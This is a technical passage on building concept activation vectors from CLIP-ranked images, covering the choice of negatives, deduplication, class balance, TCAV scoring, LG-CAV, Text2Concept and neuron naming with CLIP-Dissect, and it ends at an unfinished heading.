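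As a simplification of real networks, suppose every property in an image adds a fixed amount to the activations. Each property then contributes to $v$ in proportion to how much more often it occurs in the positive set than in the negative set. The percentages in this table are invented, and the numbers in brackets are the differences in percentage points.

| Share of images with | Positives | Lowest-scoring negatives | Random negatives | Hard negatives |
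|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 100% | 0% (+100) | 5% (+95) | 0% (+100) |
| An animal | 60% | 5% (+55) | 20% (+40) | 60% (0) |
| Grass | 40% | 70% (−30) | 20% (+20) | 40% (0) |

When we use the lowest-scoring images as negatives, the vector for "striped" contains a lot of "animal" and some "no grass". If we found that the zebra class was sensitive to this vector, we couldn't tell whether the stripes or the animal was responsible.

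A trained linear classifier may rely on such extra properties even more, because it uses anything that helps to separate the sets. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) tested this with pairs of images that differed only in whether they showed a concept, such as a timestamp. The classifier's vector separated the two sets better than a vector fitted to the concept's pattern in the activations, but it was further from the concept's true direction.

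#### The lowest-scoring images

Few images at the bottom of the column are likely to show the concept, which makes them attractive as negatives, but they tend to be easy negatives that differ from the positives in many ways at once. In the example, the image furthest from "striped" is a lawn. A classifier can distinguish a lawn from a striped shirt by colour alone, so it may not need to detect the stripes.

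The lowest-scoring images can also share an unusual style. Some images score low on almost every term, perhaps because they are blurred or are scanned documents, so they end up at the bottom of many columns. A researcher might then get similar negative sets for "striped", "wooden" and "wheel". Mean-centring the embeddings should help, because it roughly removes each image's average score over all terms.

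Huang and colleagues got better concept vectors from the two ends of the ranking than from randomly chosen images. They took equal numbers of the highest- and lowest-scoring images, with 1,000 per concept in their main experiments. Adding more images helped only up to a point. However, they trained each vector to reproduce the actual CLIP scores, and in the main experiments they also used ten labelled positives and ten labelled negatives. Their results therefore don't show that the lowest-scoring images work well as plain "no" examples.

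#### Random images

According to *Explaining Explainability* (2024), the standard negative images for CAVs are random images of the kind the target model normally handles. These vary far more than the lowest-ranked images, but some of them show the concept. If 5% of the pool is striped, 200 random negatives will contain about 10 striped images.

This does less harm than we might expect. Let $p$ be the share of negatives that really show the concept, and $\mu^0$ the average activation of images without it. If the stray positives resemble the positive set on average, then

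$$\mu^+ - \mu^- = (1-p)(\mu^+ - \mu^0)$$

If 5% of the negatives contain the concept, the vector becomes 5% shorter and keeps its direction. For a concept in half of the images, such as "outdoors", the vector loses half its length, so chance differences between the images become twice as large relative to it. CLIP's top picks may also differ from the typical stray positive, in which case the vector's direction changes too. Stray positives also affect accuracy figures, because a classifier that recognised stripes perfectly would appear to be wrong on 10 of the 200 negatives.

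The researcher can keep most striped images out of the negatives by first excluding those with the highest scores in the "striped" column, say the top 20%. But this also removes the images that score high without being striped, which would have been the most useful negatives.

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) points out that a CAV depends on which random images are used as negatives and on chance in the classifier's training. Lee and colleagues describe a variant that averages only the positives, so the choice of negatives no longer affects the vector. But with no negatives to subtract, the vector keeps everything the positives have in common, including the animals and the grass.

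#### Images of other concepts

Another option is to use the positive sets of the other concepts as negatives. *ConEx* does this, as does *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021), which uses 100 to 300 images per concept. What the vector represents then depends on the other concepts. A classifier that separates stripes from "dotted" and "zigzagged" has to learn what distinguishes stripes from other patterns, but if the other concepts are "wooden" and "wheel", it could succeed by detecting any patterned fabric.

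These negatives can also contain the concept. For example, a photo chosen for "wheel" might show a striped awning. Huang and colleagues avoided this in their labelled data by keeping only images with a single labelled concept, which reduced Broden from 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts to 17,746 images and 468 concepts.

#### Hard negatives

A hard negative has the same context as the positives but lacks the concept. For stripes, it could be a plain shirt on the same kind of hanger or a horse in the same kind of field. In the table above, hard negatives leave only the stripes in the vector because animals and grass are equally common in both sets.

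Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, chose contrasting sets by hand. They studied which concepts mattered when a classifier recognised basketball, and collected about 100 images per concept from an image search. They removed photos that showed several concepts, such as a hoop with the wooden floor, and photos with watermarks or captions. They used random images as negatives for the hoop, the ball and other parts of the game. For perceived gender and skin tone, they compared groups of basketball players with each other, so that clothing and background would be similar in both sets.

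The linear classifiers reached about 99% accuracy on the parts of the game, 94% on perceived gender and 75% on skin tone. These are different concepts, so the negatives may not explain the gap. But we would expect accuracy to fall when the context no longer helps, and lower accuracy doesn't mean that the vector is worse.

Combining two columns of CLIP scores can help find hard negatives, for example images that score high on "horse" and low on "striped". Hard negatives need more checking than easy ones because CLIP's errors matter most there. A photo of a horse that scores low on "striped" may still include a striped blanket, while nearly any low-scoring photo of a lawn has no stripes.

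### Near-duplicates and unbalanced classes

Photo collections often contain several crops of one picture or several frames of one video. These have almost identical embeddings and scores, so they appear next to each other in the ranking. If 40 of the top 100 images are versions of one deckchair picture, the positive set has only 61 different pictures, and the deckchair has 40 times the weight of any other. If CLIP is wrong about one version, it will usually be wrong about the others too.

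The stored image embeddings make it easy to filter out near-duplicates. The program goes down the ranking and skips any image whose cosine similarity to an already chosen image is too high, perhaps above 0.95. The right threshold depends on the encoder, and looking at some pairs just above and below it helps to set it. Near-duplicates should also be kept in the same set when the researcher splits the images into training and test sets. Otherwise the test partly measures whether the classifier has memorized the training images.

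Unbalanced classes are harder to deal with. The top 100 images for "striped" in ImageNet's validation set could include all 50 zebra images, and the vector would then represent zebras as much as stripes. Pfau and colleagues say that each class must contribute the same number of images to every concept set. Their example is a set for "red" made from the 100 images with the strongest red channel. Without balancing, a few classes of red objects could supply most of that set.

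Strict balance isn't always possible, because many classes have no striped members, and taking the top image from each would add plain images to the positives. A cap on positives per class, such as five, is more practical. The negatives can then come from the same classes in the same proportions, so five striped shirts in one set match five plain shirts in the other. Zebras have no plain counterparts, so the best available substitutes are horses or zebra photos edited to remove the stripes.

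### Finding positives and negatives for a brain-imaging study

Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026) dealt with most of these problems together in *From Activation to Specificity*. They looked for the parts of the human brain that represent a visual concept, so the brain takes the place of the target model, but the images have to meet the same requirements. The study used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. The scans divide the brain into small blocks called voxels. Each person in the dataset had looked at about 10,000 COCO photos, and a separate model could predict responses to photos that nobody had viewed in the scanner.

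For each of 260 concepts, Golbari and colleagues ranked about 120,000 unlabelled COCO images by their CLIP scores and took the highest-ranked images. They followed the approach of Bao and colleagues, but ranked by plain similarity instead of class probability.

Golbari and colleagues found that many of the photos the ranking returned didn't clearly show the concept, especially when the concept was complex. They attribute this to CLIP being less reliable on complex concepts and to the many objects in a typical COCO photo, but they don't say what share of the images was wrong. They then had Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model that answers questions about images in text, answer yes or no to whether the concept was present, and dropped the images that failed the check.

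To measure the effect, they located brain regions both with and without the check, by choosing the voxels that responded most strongly to the retrieved images. They then scored each region's specificity as its average response to images of the concept minus its response to the ten negatives that activated it most, in standard deviations of a voxel's responses. On measured brain data, the check raised this score from 0.27 to 0.41. On generated test images, the cleaner positives raised it from −0.44 to −0.26 but couldn't make up for the missing negatives, so the regions still responded more strongly to those ten negatives than to the concept.

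For negatives, a language model first proposed ten related concepts that can occur without the target. For "person surfing", these included "beach", "wave" and "a man fishing". The search for matching photos among those that people had viewed in the scanner then had two stages:

1. Take the 100 images with the highest CLIP scores for the rival concept, such as "beach".
2. Sort these 100 again by their distance from the target concept, so that the beaches least similar to "person surfing" come first.

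Qwen then checked each photo twice, once to confirm that the rival concept was present and once to confirm that the target was absent.

We can try the two stages on the first table, with "zebra" as the target and "grass" as the rival. The three highest scores for "grass" belong to the lawn, the horse and the zebra. Sorting them by their "zebra" scores, lowest first, keeps that order, so the zebra correctly ends up last. But it also puts the lawn ahead of the horse, which is the harder and more informative negative. The second stage therefore favors easier negatives but makes fewer mistakes. The choice of rival matters more, because if the rival is "horse", even the easiest candidates are horses.

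Depending on the concept, the photos from the scanner contained from very few to nearly 200 confirmed positives, and many pairs of target and rival had few or no confirmed negatives. Golbari and colleagues therefore also generated images. For each concept, they made 200 positives for training and 80 to 100 negatives that passed the check. They also made the hardest negatives by editing 400 to 500 positives with an image editor, which removed or replaced the concept and changed as little else as possible.

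Golbari and colleagues also compared kinds of negatives. They chose regions using one kind at a time and tested those regions against three kinds. The table lists the specificity scores.

| Negatives used to choose the region | Tested on generated negatives | Tested on photos from the scanner | Tested on edited positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| Photos from the scanner | −0.10 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
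| Photos from the 120,000 COCO images | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Edited positives | 0.45 | 0.21 | 1.42 |

Each of the three kinds of negative images tested did best against its own kind and sometimes failed against another. Regions chosen with photos from the scanner scored 0.99 on such photos and below zero on generated images. The scores are averages over the 50 highest-ranked concepts for each criterion, so they may cover different concepts. Still, the differences are large, and they suggest that a single type of negative rules out only the alternatives it contains. Combining generated, retrieved and edited images gave the best average over all the study's measures.

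With CLIP-retrieved positives and no negatives, 73.4% of the regions found in one person were unspecific. The region for "surfing", for example, probably responded to water, people or body poses. Choosing regions by specificity lowered the figure to 23%, partly because the method then named no region for many concepts. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because its training and test negatives came from the same kind of process, although the images were different.

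The check also missed some errors. For "sky", "reflection" and "lighting contrast", some of the generated negatives clearly showed the target, such as outdoor scenes with large areas of sky. Properties like these occur in so many pictures that it's hard to find a related scene without them. The whole process, including generating about 1,000 images, also took around two hours per concept on one H200 GPU. That is feasible for 260 concepts, but a list of 20,000 English words would take 40,000 hours.

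### The procedure

The pseudocode below combines the column ranking with the two-stage search for negatives. The checker can be a person or a vision-language model. If the procedure finds too few images, it returns a smaller set instead of adding weaker matches.

```
input: image embeddings X, target term t, rival terms R,
       set size k, maximum number per class c

rank all images by their CLIP score on t, highest first
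positives = empty
for each image in the first 10 × k of the ranking:
    skip it if it nearly duplicates an image in positives
    skip it if positives already has c images of its class
    if the checker finds t in the image: add it to positives
    stop when positives has k images

negatives = empty
for each rival r in R:
    pool = the 100 images with the highest CLIP scores on r
    sort pool by CLIP score on t, lowest first
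    for each image in pool:
        skip it if it nearly duplicates an image in either set
        skip it if negatives already has c images of its class
        if the checker finds r and does not find t: add it to negatives
        stop when r has supplied k / |R| images

return positives, negatives, and how many images each set is short of k
```

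## How are the chosen images and scores used to train concept vectors?

The direct method treats the images CLIP selects as if they were hand-labelled and trains the CAV's linear classifier on the target model's activations for the two sets.

For a convolutional layer, Kim and colleagues first join the values from every channel and position into one vector. A layer with 512 channels of 7 by 7 values gives 25,088 numbers per image, far more than the number of images in a typical concept set, which means many planes can separate the two sets perfectly. Averaging each channel over its positions reduces the count to 512.

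### From a concept vector to a TCAV score

To find out whether the zebra class depends on stripes, Kim and colleagues compute how fast the class's output changes when a photo's activations move along the CAV:

$$S_k(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v$$

Here $f(x)$ is the vector of activations for photo $x$, $h_k$ is the part of the network that turns these activations into the output for class $k$, and $v$ is the CAV, scaled to length 1. With only two neurons, a gradient of (0.5, −0.2) and a CAV of (0.8, 0.6) give 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28. This is positive, so a small step toward "striped" raises the zebra output for that photo. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images $X_k$ for which this happens:

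$$\text{TCAV}_k = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_k(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

If $S_k$ is positive for 45 of 50 zebra photos, the score is 0.9.

To screen out meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues typically retrain the CAV 500 times with new random negatives. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5, with a stricter threshold to correct for multiple tests. *Explaining Explainability* instead compares the scores with those of CAVs trained only on random images, which makes sense if the random CAVs' scores don't average 0.5 for a particular class and layer.

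The 500 runs change the negatives but keep the same positives. If CLIP has filled the "striped" set with zebras, the runs will all tend to give similar scores and the result will pass the test. Drawing a different 100 positives from CLIP's top 500 in each run would show how much the score depends on which images are selected, but it wouldn't reveal an error that affects all 500 images.

The score also ignores the size of $S_k$. In a network's last hidden layer, followed only by a linear output layer, the gradient is the same for every image, so each run gives a score of exactly 0 or 1. In *Visual-TCAV*, De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters. They trained small networks to recognise cucumbers, taxis and zebras, and added a letter tag for the class to between 0% and 100% of the training images. They then showed each network photos with the wrong tags. A larger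 drop in accuracy indicated that the network relied more on the tags. For the networks trained with tags, TCAV scores were high for both tags and objects, although accuracy differed greatly between networks. An estimate of how much each concept contributed to the class output followed accuracy more closely.

### LG-CAV: training on the scores themselves

Sorting images into positives and negatives discards the differences within each set. LG-CAV, the method of Huang and colleagues, keeps the CLIP scores and trains the vector to reproduce them. In its simplest form, the loss is

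$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x \in R}\big(\cos(v, f(x)) - P_x\big)^2$$

where $R$ is the set of probe images and $P_x$ is the CLIP score of image $x$ on the concept term. Training adjusts only $v$ and leaves both models unchanged.

The loss has no offset, so $v$ has to match the level of the CLIP scores as well as the differences between them. If most cosines in the target model's activation space are around 0.5, a vector can't easily reproduce scores around 0.2. Huang and colleagues therefore shift and stretch the scores first, a step they call Gaussian alignment:

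$$\tilde{P}_x = \frac{P_x - \mu_{\text{CLIP}}}{\sigma_{\text{CLIP}}}\,\sigma_{\text{target}} + \mu_{\text{target}}$$

The mean and standard deviation for CLIP come from the concept's scores on the probe images. For the target model, they come from the cosines between pairs of probe images, because the cosines with $v$ aren't known before training. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the images. Suppose CLIP's scores have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.04, and the target's cosines have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10. A CLIP score of 0.28 is two standard deviations above CLIP's mean, so it becomes 0.70, which is two standard deviations above the target's mean.

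LG-CAV also averages the concept's text embedding over several prompts, much as CLIP's developers did for ImageNet. The last addition gives some probe images more weight in the loss:

$$\omega_x = |R|\,\frac{e^{-s_x}}{\sum_{x' \in R} e^{-s_{x'}}}$$

Here $s_x$ is the standard deviation of image $x$'s cosines with a set of known positive images, so this step needs some labelled images. Huang and colleagues argue that a low $s_x$ means the image represents the concept more stably. But an image that is equally unlike all the positives also has a low $s_x$. The weights also probably don't differ much, since standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.15 give weights only about 10% apart.

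They tested the method on their reduced version of Broden and added the ordinary classification loss for the 20 labelled images they used per concept. The table gives the accuracy on the remaining labelled images, averaged over concepts, for three of the target models, where guessing would give 50%.

| Method | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CAV | 68.9% | 72.5% | 65.4% |
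| LG-CAV with unadjusted CLIP scores | 67.2% | 69.4% | 63.2% |
| With Gaussian alignment | 74.9% | 76.3% | 69.0% |
| With several prompts as well | 76.4% | 78.2% | 69.4% |
| With reweighting as well | 77.5% | 79.1% | 70.5% |

Without alignment, adding CLIP's scores produced worse vectors than training on the 20 labelled images alone. Huang and colleagues report that alignment brought the largest gain, 5.8 points on average. The ordinary CAV was trained on only those 20 images, so the results show that CLIP scores help when labels are scarce, but not whether they could replace 200 labelled images.

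A second measure rose even more, from 6.2 to 24.6 for ResNet-18. It is based on the cosine between the concept vector and the gradient of a related class, where a language model matches concepts to classes from their names alone. This is a questionable way to judge a vector. If a zebra classifier didn't use stripes, an accurate vector for "striped" could have a cosine near zero with the zebra gradient and so score poorly.

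Huang and colleagues also trained vectors without labelled concept images, leaving out the reweighting and the classification loss. They used these vectors to retrain the last layer of ImageNet classifiers, giving more weight to training images that matched a description of their class. ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 69.8% to 70.3%. The descriptions had the form "a photo of X, not Y", where Y was the class that the model most often confused with X. Since CLIP handles negation poorly, the "not Y" part may have contributed little.

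### Text2Concept: vectors without concept images

LG-CAV needs a new training run for every concept. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Concept*, train once and can then encode any number of concepts. They pass ImageNet's training images through both the target model and CLIP, and fit a linear map that predicts CLIP's embedding of an image from the target model's features. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses the same kind of map to describe what a classifier relied on, and gives its training objective as

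$$\min_{W,b}\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \lVert W f(x) + b - E(x) \rVert^2$$

where $D$ is the set of training images and $E(x)$ is CLIP's embedding of image $x$. To score a photo for "striped", we map its features into CLIP's space and take the cosine with the text embedding $t$ of "striped". The concept needs no positive or negative images.

The vector $t$ lies in CLIP's space, but we can find a matching direction in the target model's own activation space. Before dividing by the lengths, the score is

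$$(Wf(x) + b)\cdot t = f(x)\cdot(W^\top t) + b \cdot t$$

The last term is the same for every image, so the unscaled score rises fastest along $W^\top t$. That vector can replace the CAV in the TCAV formula.

A linear map can also run the other way, from CLIP's space to the target model's. Moayeri and colleagues found this less effective. The modality gap may be one reason, since the map is trained on image embeddings but is then applied to a text embedding. *TextCAVs* (2024) still uses this direction because it gives a vector directly in the target model's space. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) describes how an entrant used this method to look for trojans, which are hidden triggers planted in a network. The entrant tested many concepts on both the tampered network and an ordinary one, and listed the five concepts per class whose influence differed most.

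#### How well the linear map works

Moayeri and colleagues tested the map on target models trained only on ImageNet, with about 25 million parameters, compared with about 80 million for CLIP's image encoder. They used the models to sort images into broad categories, such as insects and carnivores, by comparing the mapped features with the category names. On a task with 17 categories, vision transformers trained without class labels reached 85% accuracy, compared with about 6% for guessing. In a few cases, a target model did better than CLIP's image encoder. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023), the longer account of the work, takes this as a sign that quite different models represent images in similar ways.

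The results for properties were weaker. On RIVAL10, a dataset with human labels for 28 attributes, a ResNet-50 had an average AUROC of 0.8. AUROC is the probability that a random image with the attribute scores higher than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. About eight of the 28 attributes had an AUROC below 0.75.

A linear map can only add up activations with fixed weights, so it may miss stripes if a layer represents them in a more complicated way. The training objective also averages the error over all images and all dimensions of the embedding, so a property that changes CLIP's embedding only slightly has little influence on $W$.

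The opposite error, in which the target model appears to represent a concept that it lacks, is harder to notice. Suppose the model recognises zebras by their shape and doesn't represent stripes at all. CLIP's embeddings of zebra photos probably encode "striped" to some degree, so the map can learn to predict "striped" from the zebra shape. Testing on striped shirts and plain horses would help to reveal the error.

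Kuroki and Yamasaki replace the linear map with a small neural network that takes in averaged activations from every convolutional layer. The network can pick up fine textures from early layers and more complicated patterns, but it can also compute a concept by combining simple features in a way the target model never does, which a linear map is less able to do.

Huang and colleagues found that Text2Concept reached 70.0% on ResNet-18, while the full version of LG-CAV reached 77.5%. They attribute the gap to Text2Concept using one map for all concepts, without training for each one. However, the comparison favours LG-CAV because LG-CAV relies on labelled images that Text2Concept doesn't need.

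### Images from a knowledge graph

Another way to get concept images without annotators is to use labels people have already entered in a public database. Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval*, used knowledge graphs, which record things and the relations between them. In the knowledge graph Wikidata, each meaning of a word has its own identifier, so apple the fruit is separate from Apple the company. The user picks a meaning, and a program collects Wikimedia Commons images labeled as depicting that item or one of its subclasses.

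This avoids CLIP's problem with ambiguous words like "crane", and CLIP's errors don't affect which images are chosen. But coverage is uneven, with 31,158 images for "cat" and only 128 for "tow truck", and Tětková and colleagues dropped subordinate concepts with fewer than 50. By contrast, CLIP can rank any collection of images for any phrase, including phrases nobody has entered in a database.

CAVs trained on 200 Wikimedia images per concept were more accurate than CAVs trained on Pascal VOC, a hand-labelled dataset, for four of the five concepts tested. In the later layers of the fine-tuned target models, the Wikimedia CAVs also classified Pascal VOC images with 73% to 97% accuracy. The Wikimedia images were not compared with a CLIP-built dataset.

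Yet the two datasets gave quite different vectors. For the same concept, the cosine between the Wikimedia CAV and the Pascal VOC CAV was only 0.15 to 0.5, compared with 0.7 to 0.85 when only the random negatives changed. Two vectors can therefore both recognise cats fairly well and still point in very different directions. Because TCAV uses the direction, a CAV from CLIP-chosen images may pass an accuracy test and still give a different TCAV score from a CAV trained on hand-labelled images.

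### How many images, and how many errors?

De Santis and colleagues started with 120 images for "striped" and 75 for "steeple", then retrained the vectors on random subsets. With 30 images, their estimate of how much the concept contributed to its class changed by less than 0.01 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even five images gave a rough estimate. They suggest using 30 to 50 images, but say this needs testing on more concepts and networks.

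Tětková and colleagues found that 30 or 50 images were too few for some concepts. With so few, accuracy was low and varied between layers. It became steadier above 200 images and was highest at 1,000. The two studies measured different things. De Santis and colleagues used the last layer of one convolutional network and computed each vector as the difference between the two sets' average activations, a method that tends to be more stable than training a classifier. They then compared each subset's vector with the vector from the full set, which included the subset's images. Tětková and colleagues trained classifiers on many layers of transformers and tested them on new images. For CLIP-chosen sets, 200 or more images therefore seem safer when the pool has enough true examples.

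De Santis and colleagues also added random images to the positives. Even when they added 30 to a set of 30, the estimated contribution rose only slightly. We can see why from the difference of averages. If a share $q$ of the positives is wrong, and the wrong images have an average activation of $\mu^e$, the vector becomes

$$v' = (1-q)(\mu^+ - \mu^-) + q(\mu^e - \mu^-)$$

where $\mu^+$ is the average of the correct positives and $\mu^-$ is the average of the negatives. If the wrong images are random and the negatives are too, $\mu^e$ and $\mu^-$ are about equal, and the last term nearly vanishes. With $q$ = 0.5, the vector is half as long but points in the same direction. Visual-TCAV divides the vector by its largest entry, so even the change in length has little effect.

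CLIP's errors are unlikely to be random. When it wrongly ranks a photo high for "striped", the photo probably has something in common with photos of striped things, such as showing an animal on a savannah. If many of the errors share the savannah background, the last term turns the vector toward it. So this experiment doesn't show that half the images in a CLIP-chosen set can be wrong without harm.

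### What else a vector learns from its images

*Explaining Explainability* studied how correlations between concepts affect their vectors, using synthetic pictures of coloured shapes. In one version of the dataset, only triangles could be red. This made the vector for "red" similar to the one for "triangle", and TCAV gave "red" a high score for the class "striped triangles". But the network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, whatever their colour, so it probably didn't use red. The vectors also reflect what a concept excludes. For example, the "red" vector pointed away from "blue" and "green", since each shape had only one colour.

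The concept's position in the images also affects the vector. When the striped parts of the concept images were all near the edges or all in the middle, the vector mainly used activations from those regions. CLIP's top-ranked photos may well show the concept large and near the centre, especially if CLIP receives only the central square of each photo. Adding shifted or mirrored copies would give some variety in position.

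High classification accuracy isn't enough to determine which layer to use. In a ResNet-50, concept vectors for "striped" were more than 96% accurate in every layer tested. Based on TCAV scores, stripes appeared to make the classes "tiger" and "leopard" more likely in layers near the end of the network, but not in earlier ones. Across 16 concepts and six classes, the direction of influence in at least a quarter of the layers differed from that in the rest for 14% of the concept-class pairs.

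The choice of negatives can make a large difference when the concept is subtle. *Explaining Explainability* trained vectors for medical features such as streaks in a skin cancer classifier, using 70 images per concept. With random skin images as negatives, the vectors were 50% to 65% accurate. With images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%. Such negatives are hard to get from CLIP because a low score doesn't establish that a feature is absent.

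### Matching CLIP and matching people

A vector trained on CLIP's scores can be wrong because it doesn't reproduce the scores, or because the scores don't match what people mean by the concept's name. We need separate tests to tell these two problems apart.

Huang and colleagues trained vectors without labelled concept images, then checked how well the vectors agreed with CLIP. The concepts were descriptions such as "a cat animal with orange, gold, and red stripes". For each one, they treated the 50 test images with the highest CLIP scores as the correct answers and counted how many were among the vector's top 100. The share was 73% to 86%, depending on the target model, compared with about 5% for random vectors. The vectors had learned most of CLIP's ranking, but the test didn't measure whether CLIP had chosen the right images.

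Testing a CAV on more CLIP-chosen images has the same limitation, and the test is also easy if the positives and negatives come from opposite ends of the ranking. Measuring agreement with people requires human labels, as in the tests on Broden and RIVAL10. In the Broden test, though, human labels had also helped to train the vectors.

Some of the remaining errors come from CLIP's scores. When Huang and colleagues replaced CLIP with EVA-CLIP, a version with improved training, and kept the target models and labels the same, accuracy on Broden's human labels rose from 77.5% to 79.9% for ResNet-18 and from 79.1% to 82.1% for DenseNet-121. But a stronger encoder doesn't always produce better vectors. ViT-B/32 gave slightly better ones than the larger ViT-L/14 (78.2% against 77.5% for ResNet-18). Huang and colleagues suggest that ViT-B/32's larger patches capture the image as a whole, which makes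 its scores easier for the target model to reproduce.

The choice of layer had a larger effect. With CLIP's scores unchanged, using an intermediate layer instead of the last one lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 71.0% for ResNet-18 and from 70.5% to 60.8% for ViT-B. Better concept images might not help much at intermediate layers, because a single direction there may not represent the concept well.

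## How does CLIP name a neuron?

Training a concept vector starts with a term and looks for the matching direction in the target model. To name a neuron, we start with the neuron and look for the term that describes what it responds to. CLIP-Dissect, from Oikarinen and Weng, does this in three steps:

1. Compute the similarity matrix $P$.
2. Run the same probe images through the target model and record the neuron's activation on each one, averaged over positions if the neuron is a channel.
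3. Compare these activations with each column of $P$ and choose the term whose column fits them best.

When we name a neuron, its top images are the ones that activate it most, and CLIP plays no part in choosing them. This differs from choosing images for a term like "striped", where the top images are the ones that score highest on the term. If a neuron's top images show a zebra, a barber pole and a striped shirt, we only need CLIP to find a word that fits all three.

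### Which column fits best?

The obvious measure is the cosine similarity between the neuron's activations and a term's column, but it works badly. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. Baselines probably matter too. The scores in any column lie in a narrow band around their mean, so before centring, the columns for "striped" and "outdoors" point in nearly the same direction. (A later variant for training CBMs, cosine-cubed, standardises and cubes the values first.)

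Weighted pointwise mutual information, or WPMI, uses only the set $B$ of images that activate the neuron most. It starts with the row softmax from before, with a scale $a$ in place of the factor of 100, which gives term $t$ a probability $p(t \mid x_i)$ on image $x_i$. The competition between terms causes trouble when choosing photos but makes sense when we want a single name. WPMI then multiplies the probabilities over the set:

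$$p(t \mid B) = \prod_{x_i \in B} p(t \mid x_i)$$

The product favours terms that fit every image. Suppose "zebra" has probabilities of 0.7, 0.01 and 0.01 on the three images above, and "striped" has 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. The product is 0.00007 for "zebra" and 0.018 for "striped", so "striped" scores far higher.

But a word like "photo" also fits every image, and it would fit any other neuron's images just as well. WPMI therefore subtracts a second term:

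$$\text{WPMI}(t) = \log p(t \mid B) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

The prior $p(t)$ is the average of $p(t \mid B')$ over the top sets $B'$ of all the neurons in the layer, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. Take a neuron with two top images and let $\lambda = 1$. If "striped" has probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20 and a prior of 0.002, it scores

$$\ln\frac{0.30 \times 0.20}{0.002} = \ln 30 \approx 3.4$$

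If "photo" has probabilities of 0.60 and 0.60 and a prior of 0.30, it scores

$$\ln\frac{0.60 \times 0.60}{0.30} = \ln 1.2 \approx 0.18$$

Without the prior, "photo" would have won by 0.36 to 0.06. With these numbers, "striped" wins for any $\lambda$ above about 0.36.

The prior also makes a neuron's name depend on the other neurons in its layer. If half the neurons in a layer respond to stripes, the prior for "striped" rises, which lowers the term's score for all of them.

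### Soft membership

WPMI needs a fixed number of top images, and Oikarinen and Weng used 28. The right number probably differs between neurons, since the probe images might include hundreds of striped things but only five ukuleles. Their solution, SoftWPMI, gives each image a probability $m_i$ of belonging to the set. An image in the set multiplies the product by $p(t \mid x_i)$, and an image outside it multiplies the product by 1, so the expected factor is

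$$m_i\,p(t \mid x_i) + (1 - m_i) = 1 + m_i\big(p(t \mid x_i) - 1\big)$$

If we treat the memberships as independent, the full score is

$$\text{SoftWPMI}(t) = \sum_i \log\Big(1 + m_i\big(p(t \mid x_i) - 1\big)\Big) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

where the prior now averages the soft products instead. The membership falls in a straight line from 0.998 for the image that activates the neuron most to 0.97 for the 100th, and is zero for all others. The softmax scale is $a = 10$, and $\lambda = 1$.

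Because the memberships are at least 0.97 but less than 1, one odd image can't rule out a name. If a term has a probability of zero on the 100th image, that image contributes a factor of 0.03 instead of 0.

With a long list of terms, the effect goes further. Suppose an image's CLIP scores all lie between 0.15 and 0.35. At a scale of 10, the best term then gets at most $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the probability of the worst. Spread over 20,000 terms, no probability can exceed about 0.0004, which is much smaller than $1 - m_i$. In that case

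$$\log\big(1 - m_i + m_i\,p\big) \approx \log(1 - m_i) + \frac{m_i}{1 - m_i}\,p$$

The first part is the same for every term, so the terms' scores differ only in a weighted sum of their probabilities. The weight is 499 for the top image and 32 for the 100th. With a long list, SoftWPMI therefore behaves more like a weighted average than a strict product, and a term can score highest without fitting every image. The scores are typically a few tenths, much smaller than the 3.4 in the example.

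### Testing on neurons with known names

Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on the 1,000 output neurons of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each neuron's correct name is the name of its class, and they gave CLIP-Dissect the 1,000 class names as its concept terms. The table lists how often it chose exactly the right name. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

| Measure of fit | CIFAR-100 images | Broden images | ImageNet validation images |
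|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 8.5% | 5.7% | 15.9% |
| Rank reorder | 36.3% | 57.5% | 89.8% |
| WPMI | 23.8% | 47.1% | 87.0% |
| SoftWPMI | 46.2% | 70.5% | 95.0% |

Rank reorder compares the order of the images in the column with their order by activation. Oikarinen and Weng chose the WPMI settings that worked best on this same layer, so WPMI's low score isn't due to poor settings.

The 95.0% comes from nearly ideal conditions. The photos show objects that CLIP recognises well. Each class has only 50 photos, so at least half of a neuron's top 100 images must show other classes, but the weights fall so steeply that the first 50 images account for about 78% of the total weight.

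Restricting the list of terms to the class names helps even more, because the list then always contains the right answer and leaves out alternatives like "animal", "fur" and "photo". The list of 20,000 common English words often lacks the exact name, since it contains only single words and so leaves out names like "sea lion". Oikarinen and Weng therefore measured how close in meaning the chosen word was to the class name, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings in a separate language model. The average was 0.97 with the class names, 0.53 with the 20,000 words and 0.42 with 3,000 words. The 20,000-word list gave better names than the 3,000-word list, even though it includes more wrong ones.

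Still, 0.53 was well above the 0.30 for Network Dissection and the 0.28 for MILAN, a method that trains a captioning model on human descriptions of neurons. Of the scene classifier's 267 output neurons whose names are in Broden, Network Dissection named 43.8% correctly, while CLIP-Dissect named 58.1% correctly with the same images and terms but without Broden's labels.

### Names for hidden neurons

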